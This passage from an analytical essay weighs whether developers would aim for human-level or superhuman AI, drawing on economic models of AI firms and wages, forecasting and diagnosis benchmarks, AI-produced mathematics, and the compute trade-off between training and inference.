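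Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed a notable human limitation and think it explains why machines are so far ahead of people at chess. They think it doesn't matter in most other areas, which don't need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

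This is convincing about reaction times, but it undervalues speed in ordinary work. Many clients would rather have a legal opinion this afternoon than next month. Speed can also improve quality. A human-level AI researcher that does a year's work in a day can try approaches that no person would have time to try, and some of the results will look superhuman.

### Fourteen workers and any number of machines

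The shipping example has one buyer and a few sellers. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model a small economy in which people and copies of an AI system form firms, and competition between firms determines wages. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they present the results as consequences of the model's assumptions rather than forecasts.

The main example has 14 workers. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers, who score 1 at coding and 9 at writing. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both. Each worker also has a coordination score for how well they help others work together, which is 0.97 for coordinators and 0.75 for coders and writers.

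The firms' product needs both skills, so being very good at one does not make up for being bad at the other. Imas and colleagues capture this with a harmonic mean. They first average each skill across the firm's members, then calculate

competence = 2 ÷ (1/average coding + 1/average writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer working alone. A firm with one coder and one writer averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 2 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5) = 5. An ordinary average would give 5 in all three cases, but the harmonic mean is lower when the two skills are unequal.

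In this economy, running one copy of an AI system costs 1, and wages are in the same unit. If the six coders are the only people, each earns 1.49. When the writers join them, each of the twelve earns 4.13, although nobody's skills have improved. Adding the coordinators raises each specialist's pay to 4.15, and the coordinators, who would rank last on a test of individual skill, earn 2.41 each.

Firms also have to choose their size. If *m* is the number of workers and *c* is their average coordination score, then

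output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term combines what workers gain from building on each other's work with what they lose to meetings, misunderstandings and divided attention. While *c* is below 1, the losses eventually win, and output per worker is highest at

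best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

For coders and writers, this gives a firm of six people. With a coordinator in each firm, it becomes seven.

Now the firms can run as many copies of an AI as they like. In the mildest case, which the paper calls minimal AGI, each copy matches the average person working alone. That is a low standard, because that person has a competence of about 1.7, compared with 5 for a balanced pair. All 14 people stay employed, but specialist wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinator wages from 2.41 to 1.30.

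Wages fall even though human teams still produce much more per worker than AI firms do. People had been earning extra partly because they were scarce. Anyone can now start an AI firm, and these firms add output until the product's price falls to their cost of making it. Human teams have to sell at that price too, so the running cost of AI limits what people can earn. In the shipping example, by contrast, the human wage limited what AI could charge.

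Next, Imas and colleagues model what they call supercompetent AI. They raise the AI's task skills above 9, so that it beats every human at both coding and writing, and leave its coordination unchanged. Specialists now earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48, not far above the 0.25 that people get by staying out of production. The specialists form teams that sell to a niche market with limited total demand. The coordinators work alongside AI, and they out-earn the specialists because each raises the output of some very capable copies. AI firms still have about seven members.

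They change size only when coordination improves, as the table shows. The last row shows the paper's version of superintelligence, which exceeds every human at both tasks and at coordination.

| AI in the model | Task skills | Coordination score | AI firms in the large market | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | About the human average | Below 1 | About 7 copies each | All 14 employed |
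| Supercompetent | Above every human | No higher than 1 | About 7 copies each | Specialists in the niche market, coordinators with AI |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best human at everything | Above 1 | One giant firm | All specialists, some coordinators |
| Superintelligence | Above every human | Above 1 | One giant firm | Specialists in the niche market, no coordinators |

Better task skills help firms of every size equally, so they don't produce giant firms. If each copy becomes twice as competent, a firm of seven and a firm of seven thousand both double their output, and seven remains the best size.

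Better coordination helps large firms more. The best size is 34 when the coordination score is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size. With a score of 1.05, output per copy rises by about 3.5% each time a large firm doubles its number of copies, so the largest firm can always undercut the rest. One firm ends up supplying the whole market if the market is big enough to absorb its output. The niche market is too small for that, which is why people can still find work there.

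Imas and colleagues give reasons to think AI could pass this threshold when people can't. Human managers have limited attention, lose information whenever they hand work over, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model have identical parameters, can pass on their entire working notes, and can pursue the same goal. Today's systems are far from this. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost context or checked their work badly. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between agents.

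Coordination can also put people out of work suddenly. In a variant of the model, people refuse to work for less than 1, the cost of one AI copy. Imas and colleagues fix the AI's task skills at 4, well below a coder's 9 at coding, and slowly raise its coordination score. At about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human ones, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero, even though the AI beats none of them at their own trade. When they hold coordination at 0.96 and raise task skills instead, people gradually lose their places in mixed firms.

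How much weight these results deserve depends on the model's assumptions. The model includes only two task skills, and the authors admit that its formula for output is a little "ad hoc". It also assumes that every firm breaks even and that any newcomer who could make a profit can enter. The results for superintelligence apply only when AI has just crossed the thresholds, so they don't show that the surviving specialist jobs would still exist later.

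The assumption in Imas and colleagues' model that matters most for a developer's choice of target is that a copy always rents for 1, whether its competence is 1.7 or far above 9. Real AI companies charge more for better models, which may also cost more to run. The fixed rent rules out any premium for superhuman performance, as if every developer already had an equally good system. The model is therefore good evidence about how workers and buyers might divide the gains, but it can't show whether a developer would earn more by going beyond human level.

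### Headroom and luck

So far, superhuman systems have always found much better strategies than the experts used. Some tasks leave little room to improve on experts, and noughts and crosses leaves none because experts already play it perfectly.

Chance limits headroom too. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure their error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means a win and 0 a loss. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

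expected error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster would predict 70% and have an expected squared error of 0.21, while a good human forecaster who predicts 65% would have one of 0.2125. No system, however intelligent, could improve on that human's expected error by more than 0.0025, because the remaining error comes from the uncertainty of the election itself.

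Narayanan and Kapoor call this remaining part "irreducible error", and argue that people are already close to the limit at many important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own interests.

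The argument has a gap, because *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. A system that reads every local newspaper in the country may work out that the candidate's chance is 90%, which lowers its expected error to 0.09. Better information can therefore reduce some of the error that seemed irreducible. The two authors also admit that their predictions need to be more precise, since it isn't clear whether AI should get credit for beating people who are simply overconfident or impatient.

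They criticise existing persuasion tests for requiring too little of the people being persuaded. In some, participants only had to say they believed a claim. In others, they donated a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Such tests can't show whether AI can talk someone into seriously harming their own interests.

### Forecasting

Forecasting has better data, because the platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question on that summer's questions. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

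The bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 1.25. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and six finished in the top ten, down from nine the season before.

On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and bots held three of the top five places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but has since changed his mind.

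The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

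If people are near the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and AI is approaching it from below, we would expect parity. But we would also see parity for a few months if AI were on its way to surpassing people. The improvement between spring and summer was too small to distinguish the two. Many tournament questions also concern things like Tesla's deliveries, so they only partly test a prediction about geopolitics.

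Market prices are another hint that there is little headroom. On ForecastBench's market questions, each forecaster sees the current market price and can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every human and AI forecaster with enough resolved questions against that price. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably scored better. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. A market price combines information from many people and, by now, many bots, so it is a harder standard than any individual expert.

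However, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That requires an average return of about 5% a day, compounded. Alexander believes the founder, and the claim may well be true, but founders whose AIs lost money are less likely to talk about it, and strategies that work with small sums often fail with large ones.

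In trading, even a small improvement on human experts can be valuable. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader knows from an AI system that the real chance is 52%. The expected profit is 4% per bet, so a thousand independent bets of $1,000 each would earn about $40,000 on average, even though the same advantage would barely show in tournament scores. Once other traders have the same system, the price moves to 52 cents and the profit disappears.

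For buyers who only want good forecasts, the main benefits of AI so far are lower prices and faster results. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A company that can afford one such forecast a year could get one from an AI system before every meeting, even if each is no better than a human team's. Alexander thinks the open question is whether AI is equally good at unusual questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

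### Diagnosis

In medical diagnosis, a case usually has a right answer that someone eventually finds, so chance should matter less. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science*, of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, weigh each test's cost against what it might reveal, and debate the diagnosis.

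The 304 hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the results for these and for a second set based on American emergency admissions.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| Emergency admissions | 80% | 47% (access to references not stated) | |

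On the hard cases, the system leads doctors who work from memory by 61 percentage points, and doctors who can use textbooks and search the internet by 47. In 2025, an earlier version scored 85.5% against 20% for 21 doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected to that comparison because the doctors had no textbooks and no colleagues to ask, and because 21 was too few for broad conclusions. The new study answers the complaint about textbooks, and the gap is still very large.

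Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the study of Microsoft's diagnostic AI compared it only with generalists working alone, although specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. The study therefore shows that performance can go well beyond a general practitioner's, but not how far it can go beyond the best specialist's. The comparison with generalists is the relevant one for a patient in a small town with no specialist within 200 kilometres, but not for a large teaching hospital.

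In the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and Microsoft's panel of agents added some further improvement. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that wants better diagnoses would therefore benefit from progress in general models, even if it used them only for medicine.

Here the AI did better than the doctors in the study and also saved money. According to 박, Microsoft estimates that the system cut the cost of reaching a diagnosis to a half or a third of that of existing systems by avoiding unnecessary tests. But a correct diagnosis is worth most when it changes the treatment, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that these simulations did not establish whether patients would do better.

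There is some reason to be cautious about assuming that results from simulated cases will carry over to hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. MAI-DxO works very differently and may not have the same fault. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be far more informative than another set of published cases.

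### Mathematics

Mathematics has no visible ceiling, since there is always a harder theorem. It also offers the clearest evidence of AI performance above the best human experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the field's most famous open problem.

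On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Most prove or disprove a general statement, and only 21% are counterexamples. At least three are of the kind that could earn a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

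Each result took an average of three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. This is fast and cheap by any human standard, even after allowing for the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress. Speed and price are only part of the achievement, because good mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades, and the alternative to the AI proof was often no proof.

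Experts also judged some of the work to be good mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both apply a technique that Sauer had developed with colleagues to problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be. Few human specialists would have known both areas well enough to try it. Part of what looks like superior insight may therefore be broader knowledge, which a general model has even when it is no cleverer than the specialists in any one field.

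The errors look more human. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This removes most of the need for human referees, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Few businesses have a comparable way to check results. A shipping company can't use a computer to certify that its new route plan is the best possible, so it would need more time and money to find out how good its superhuman planner is.

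Yet hardly anyone would pay for most of these theorems. One of OpenAI's results, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, makes certain algorithms for testing whether a number is prime fully reliable, but the existing versions are already fast and almost never wrong. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. Engineers constantly compute Fourier transforms, but Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy the new method soon. Aaronson does expect some practical value once people, or other AI systems, understand the new ideas and build on them.

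Theorems are also hard to sell, because nobody can patent them and anyone can use a published proof for free. Mathematics has far more room for performance above human experts than forecasting does, but a forecaster with a two-point advantage over the market can more easily make money from that advantage.

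## Compute needed to reach and run each target

The three hours of computing behind each of OpenAI's theorems don't include the training run that produced the model. Within limits, a developer can use more compute for training and less for inference, or the reverse, and get equal performance, which is called the training-inference trade-off. Training runs of the same size can therefore produce a model that does human-level work with little inference compute and a model that does superhuman work with more.

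### Moving compute between training and use

The simplest way to reduce the compute needed to run a model is to make it smaller and train it for longer. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text (words or parts of words) takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Each token the trained model processes or generates takes about 2N FLOP. Halving N therefore halves the compute needed to run the model, and doubling D at the same time keeps the training compute unchanged.

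Accuracy depends on both numbers. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a model's error in predicting text roughly follows

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here E is the error that no model could remove, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. A smaller model makes the second term larger, and more text makes the third term smaller. For any given error, one mix of N and D needs the least training compute. Researchers call this mix Chinchilla-optimal, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. Training a smaller model on more text is called "overtraining", and it can save a developer that expects many users far more inference compute than the extra training uses.

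*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the extreme example of Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Useful text is running short, so the paper proposes a method that uses several times the training compute without making the finished model slower at generating text. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to *AI software progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI.

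A developer can also use less compute for training and more for inference, for example by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some science and mathematics tests, a model that can't reason this way would need ten times the training compute to do as well as one that can.

Another method is to let the model try many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

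1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that finds a proof in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 300 attempts. That helps only if something can pick out the correct proof. A proof checker can do this with very little compute, but to choose among 300 drafts of a legal brief, a lawyer would have to read them all or another model would have to judge them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses the use of a model as the judge, in a simplified mathematical setting. In that analysis, extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

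Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) measured how far several of these methods can trade training compute against inference compute. The table converts its results into approximate multiples. Pruning removes the least important parameters and retrains the rest. Epoch AI's data on pruning came from image recognition. Hex is a board game in which the program can search possible future moves.

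| Technique | Compute saved | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer training | 5 times less inference | 16 times more training |
| Pruning | 10 times less inference | 5 times more training |
| Many attempts, costly checking | 10 times less training | 28 times more inference |
| Many attempts, cheap checking | 1,000 times less training | 1,000,000 times more inference |
| Searching ahead in Hex, weak play | 10 times less training | 40 times more inference |

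Combining techniques usually saves less than the product of their separate savings, because several work in the same way. Epoch AI thought that combinations could save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most. In Hex, the trade-off between training and search also disappeared as the program approached perfect play, where only one mix of the two was good enough. A developer therefore has less freedom to choose the mix on a task where its system is already close to the best possible performance.

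### Why twice the compute can yield four times the output

Epoch AI later expressed the trade-off as a formula for how much work an AI system can do, such as how many lines of code of a given quality it can write. The formula gives the output f(T, I) in terms of training compute T and inference compute I, and it follows from two assumptions.

1. With a given model, output is proportional to inference compute, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g. A developer that doubles I can run twice as many copies, and twice as many copies do twice as much work.
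2. If the developer divides training compute by any number *x*, it can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by *x^c*. In symbols, f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c). When *c* is 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference.

Since the second assumption holds for every *x*, we can set *x* equal to T. Training compute then becomes 1, and f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × T^c, and g(1) is just a constant. Therefore

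output is proportional to I × T^c

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for training and another 10^26 for inference. If it doubles only the inference compute, it can run twice as many copies, which doubles its output. If it doubles only the training compute and *c* is 1, it gets a model that needs half as much inference for each piece of work, which also doubles its output. If it doubles both, it runs twice as many copies of a model that is twice as efficient, so doubling its total compute from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP quadruples its output.

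In general, doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+c). The best value for *c* is uncertain. The table's figures for longer training imply a *c* of about 0.6, which would make the multiple 3 instead of 4, while a *c* of 2 would make it 8. Any positive *c* gives increasing returns, so output grows by a larger factor than compute.

A developer trains one model and copies the result, so it can justify spending far more on that model than anyone would spend on educating one person. By contrast, when an accounting firm doubles its staff, someone has to train every new accountant, and better training for one does nothing for the rest.

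The second assumption looks implausible, since nobody could replace a whole training run with inference, but increasing returns require only a weaker version of it. A developer that doubles T and I together keeps the ratio between them the same, so the trade-off only has to hold for ratios near the one it already uses. Epoch AI expects the increasing returns to end eventually, because any piece of work needs some minimum computation and because more training eventually stops improving performance on a given task, as it does almost immediately for noughts and crosses.

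### How much training a workload justifies

A developer usually starts with a market and has to decide how large a training run it deserves. Suppose a company wants an AI system to prepare tax returns as well as a competent accountant. Call the workload W, and choose its units so that the inference compute needed is W/T^c. The company wants to minimise

total compute = T + W/T^c

More training raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

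1 − cW/T^(c+1) = 0, so T = (cW)^(1/(c+1))

If *c* is 1, the best amount of training compute is √W. Inference compute is then W/√W = √W, so the company should divide its compute equally between training and inference. If the workload grows a hundredfold, the best amount of training compute grows tenfold.

In the table, the units of compute are arbitrary, and W is 10,000 for a million returns.

| Plan | Training | Inference | Total | Inference per million returns |
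|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million returns | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 million returns, same model | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 |
| 100 million returns, ten times the training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 |

If the company kept its first model as demand grew, it would use about five times as much compute as it needed to. If it trained the larger model and only a million returns came in, it would also use about five times as much as it needed to, 1,010 units instead of 200. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same even split, but states that it assumes developers know their future demand, which they don't.

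The result doesn't depend much on the exact value of *c*. The best share of compute for training is c/(1 + c), so raising *c* from 1 to 2 increases that share only from a half to two-thirds. With *c* at 2, a workload a hundred times larger would justify nearly five times the training compute, instead of ten times.

OpenAI's compute spending roughly fits this prediction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the company split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. But in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the prediction fits well only if experiments count as training. Counting them seems reasonable, since they are also a one-time expense that benefits the company every time someone uses the model, but the formula wasn't designed to include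 them.

The two targets differ in how a company would use the extra training. A company that aims for human-level AI would choose the last row of the table. Its tax returns are as good as before, and each takes a tenth of the inference compute. A company that aims for superhuman AI could spend the same 1,000 units on training a larger model, keep using 100 units of inference per million returns, and produce better returns, perhaps by finding legal savings that hardly any accountant would notice. The formula covers only the first company, because W is defined for a fixed standard of work and the second company raises that standard.

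The size of a training run doesn't show which target a developer has chosen. A human-level assistant for a billion people may justify a larger run than a superhuman system for a few hundred laboratories. If the assistant's developer later wants better work instead of cheaper work, it already has the chips, data and engineers.

### Where more copies stop helping

The formula treats a thousand copies of a weak model as a substitute for fewer copies of a strong one. This is roughly right for sorting invoices, but not for problems the weak model rarely or never solves. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a certain proof on each attempt, it needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of success, which a better model reached in 300 attempts, and if its chance is zero, more attempts won't help.

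Ruiloba Portilla compared the scores of many models with the number of tokens they used. Using more tokens always brought diminishing gains, and in every period studied, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

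Ruiloba Portilla estimates that this exchange trades 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference compute for one of training compute. The token counts imply only about 1.2, and the true figure may be lower still because a token from a smaller model usually takes less compute. Either way, a *c* near 1 looks about right for this test and these models.

The amount of training compute that extra inference compute can replace differs between tasks. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day in 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used nine times as much training compute for the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test that simulates customer service. The smaller model probably benefited most on tasks where it already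 had most of the necessary skills and only needed more tokens to apply them.

Overtraining also has a limit, because a small model has little capacity and common tasks use it up first. Huang and colleagues, whom Ruiloba Portilla cites, found that below a certain size a model can't learn the rarest and most complex tasks in its data, however much data it gets. This limit affects both targets. An overtrained model may match an accountant on ordinary tax returns but fail on the unusual ones, for which people most want an expert.

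Within these limits, a developer can improve performance by using more inference compute before it trains a better model. Epoch AI pointed out in 2023 that a company could use a lot of inference compute to make an existing model perform, on some tasks, like one trained with 100 times as much compute. The company couldn't afford to offer this to millions of customers, but it could do so for its own researchers or a few clients. Superhuman work may therefore appear first in small amounts, on tasks where results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while the mass-market product is still at human level.

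### Cheap students of expensive teachers

Distillation is the main way to turn a capable model into one that takes less compute to run. The developer has a large model, the teacher, answer many thousands of questions. The developer then discards the answers that fail a check and trains a smaller model, the student, to predict the rest. The student doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error, because the teacher has already found them. The developer can also spend far more inference compute on each of the teacher's answers than a customer would pay for, because each answer is generated only once for training and the student then serves every customer.

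DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, the company used the model to prepare about 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them. On the school mathematics competition where R1-Zero scored 71%, R1 scored 79.8%. A smaller model with 14 billion parameters scored 69.7%, and one with 7 billion scored 55.5%.

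DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. It scored 47% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. For a small model, learning from a stronger one worked much better than learning from its own attempts. But the competition is a narrow test, and a distilled model may lose some of its teacher's rarer skills without losing many points on it.

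Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the developer already has the teacher model. Suppose that training a human-level model directly takes 300 units of compute, training a superhuman teacher takes 1,000, and distilling a human-level student from it takes 30. A company that wants only the human-level model should train it directly, because the teacher and student together take 1,030 units. A company that has already built the superhuman model needs only 30 more units to produce a human-level one, a tenth of what a company with the lower target would use.

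The invented figure of 30 units is 3% of the teacher's compute, a ratio with one real precedent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, describes DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio for a modern general model could be quite different.

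A developer can also distil from a model it doesn't own if it can buy enough of that model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with little compute can keep up this way. These companies have a clear motive to try, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A model trained on another model's answers can match or surpass that model. A developer can let a model reason for a long time, keep its best answers, and train a new model of the same size to give those answers quickly. It can then repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, by learning to choose moves directly that it had previously needed a search to find. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for such a loop in language models are in place, because inference is getting cheaper,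 but says no one can tell from public data whether developers are running it. A company could begin such a loop to make human-level work cheaper and end up with a model that exceeds human level.

### An estimate for human-level automation

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) estimates how much compute it would take to automate all human work. It measures compute in effective FLOP, which adjust for improvements in algorithms since early 2025. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the operations, each of its operations counts as two effective FLOP.

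In GATE, training compute mainly determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" do them. One digital worker does as much of a task as one person would. The model orders all tasks from easiest to hardest, and AI can do 10% of them at the start. By default, the hardest task requires a training run of 10^36.5 effective FLOP, about 60 billion times the largest run at the beginning of 2025.

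With the default settings, automation starts to spread at about 10^30.5 effective FLOP. After that, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points:

| Effective training compute, FLOP | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^30.5 | 10% |
| 10^32.5 | 40% |
| 10^34.5 | 70% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% |

GATE lets extra inference compute make up for too little training compute, within limits. If training falls short of what a task requires by a factor of ten, a digital worker for that task needs 100 times as much inference compute. If it falls short by more than a factor of about 300, AI can't do the task at all. For the hardest task, a digital worker needs at least 10^24 effective FLOP a year. With early-2025 algorithms, that is about 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips running all year. If the training run is ten times too small, the same worker needs about 3,300 chips.

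Under these rules, AI could start automating new tasks with a training run of about 10^28 effective FLOP and a great deal of inference. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 ordinary FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year for the two years after GATE's starting point, a run of that size at the end of 2026 would count as 5 × 10^28 effective FLOP, above the threshold. If they became three times as efficient each year, it would count as 4.5 × 10^27, less than half the threshold.

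The 10^36.5 figure deserves much less trust than the model's structure. Epoch AI took it from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it from biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs and the computation evolution needed to produce one. GATE lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41, a 100-million-fold range. The model also assumes that a single number, effective compute, ranks all tasks by difficulty. An AI system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't load a washing machine would fit this ranking poorly, at least if loading the machine was expected to be the easier task.

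GATE has no estimate for broadly superhuman AI, because its scale ends when AI can do every task that people do, and training beyond that point has no effect. AI can do 55% of the tasks at 10^33.5 effective FLOP, but automating the rest takes a training run 1,000 times larger. In GATE, a model with 1,000 times the training it needs for bookkeeping still keeps books only at a human level, though what is known about general training suggests that it would do more than that.

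### How fast the requirements are changing

Compute is growing fast enough that even GATE's numbers are worth considering. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew roughly fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

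The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total AI compute grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Their share can't rise indefinitely, so training runs will eventually have to grow at the pace of chip production unless developers divert compute from serving customers.

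Developers are also getting more out of each chip. According to the same Epoch AI page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. This lowers the running cost of both targets and gives developers some reason to choose models that use more inference, since that is the part getting cheaper.

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute needed to reach any fixed standard, and human-level AI is a fixed standard, or nearly so. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a weighted average of 60 times a year and a median of 16. After three years, a model that now takes 10^27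 FLOP to train would take 10^24 at Epoch AI's central rate, but more than 10^26 at its low one. A developer aiming for broadly superhuman AI would probably use the same improvements to build a better model, so its training runs needn't shrink.

These rates may not apply to a developer that stops scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer kinds of language model by retraining them at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found together increase efficiency more than 20,000-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress of the past decade may have increased efficiency only 20-fold.

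If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale. A developer that kept its training runs at the size needed for human-level AI would miss that part of the gain. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the 20,000 figure depends on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude.

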